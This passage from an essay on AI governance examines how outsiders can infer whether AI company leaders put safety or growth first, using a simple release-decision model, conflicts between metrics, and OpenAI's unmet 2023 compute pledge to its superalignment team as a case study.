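where B is the gain from releasing it, H is the harm if things go wrong, p is the probability the leader gives to that harm, and w is how much the leader cares about it compared with the gain. Let B be 1 and H be 50, so the leader releases the model whenever p × w is below 0.02. One leader cares fully about the harm (w = 1) and thinks it has a 1% chance. Another cares a tenth as much (w = 0.1) and thinks it has a 10% chance. For both, p × w is 0.01, so both release the model. They could have identical revenue targets, launch dates and test results, and a reader who had every document in both companies' files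 except those recording their beliefs could not tell them apart.

A metric is weaker evidence of a leader's priorities when it serves several aims. Anthropic says that it needs revenue to influence how AI develops. A leader who believes this would probably set a high revenue target, but so would one who only wants money. Companies also tend to count whatever is easy to count. And once outsiders treat a safety metric as a sign of good character, companies have a reason to publish one whatever their priorities.

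This seems right about motives, and it should make people slower to call an executive greedy or sincere based on a dashboard. But a regulator deciding whether to trust a company's release process mostly needs to predict whether the company will release a dangerous model, and p × w is enough for that as long as beliefs stay the same. If new tests convince both leaders that the chance of harm is 10%, the first stops the release and the second goes ahead.

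Outsiders can therefore learn much more from a leader's conduct when they also have evidence of what the leader believes. A published risk estimate, or a private one in a court exhibit, gives outsiders some idea of p. But the estimate may be biased, because people who want to release a model may persuade themselves that it is safe. If a leader's estimate of the danger always falls just below the point where he would have to stop, w may have influenced p.

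### Looking for the number that gave way

Outsiders can learn the most about a company's priorities when two of its metrics conflict. A company can raise revenue and improve its safety test results in the same quarter without revealing which it values more, but when it can't do both, it has to choose. An outsider can look for such a conflict, find out which metric got worse, and then list the other explanations and the evidence that would rule them out.

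In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team needed the same scarce chips as ChatGPT and research on new models. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it never received anything near 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

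OpenAI did not keep its safety commitment, and there are several possible reasons. It may have planned to provide most of the compute in the later years, or every team may have been short of chips. Altman's allies may have distrusted the safety team because Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had voted to dismiss him. Executives may also have thought the team's research unpromising. The schedule for providing the 20% would test the first explanation. Records of how much compute other research teams requested and received would test the second, since a shortage alone would not explain the refusals if those teams got most of what they asked for. Neither the schedule nor the records are public, so the episode is fairly strong evidence that the promise was weak but only moderate evidence about what Altman wanted.

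One conflict is usually weak evidence of a company's priorities, but several together can be strong. If an event is 1.5 times as likely at a company that puts growth first as at one that puts safety first, five independent events of that kind would raise an undecided outsider's confidence that growth comes first from 50% to 88%, because they multiply the odds by about 7.6 (1.5⁵). But if all five have the same innocent cause, such as a year-long chip shortage, they are little stronger as evidence than one.

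Outsiders also see only the conflicts that became public. If a safety team loses an argument quietly, or wins before anyone sets a launch date, there is no paused launch to report. People who lose are more likely to leak, while companies are more likely to announce cases in which they chose caution. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so a count of public conflicts can't show how often safety teams win.
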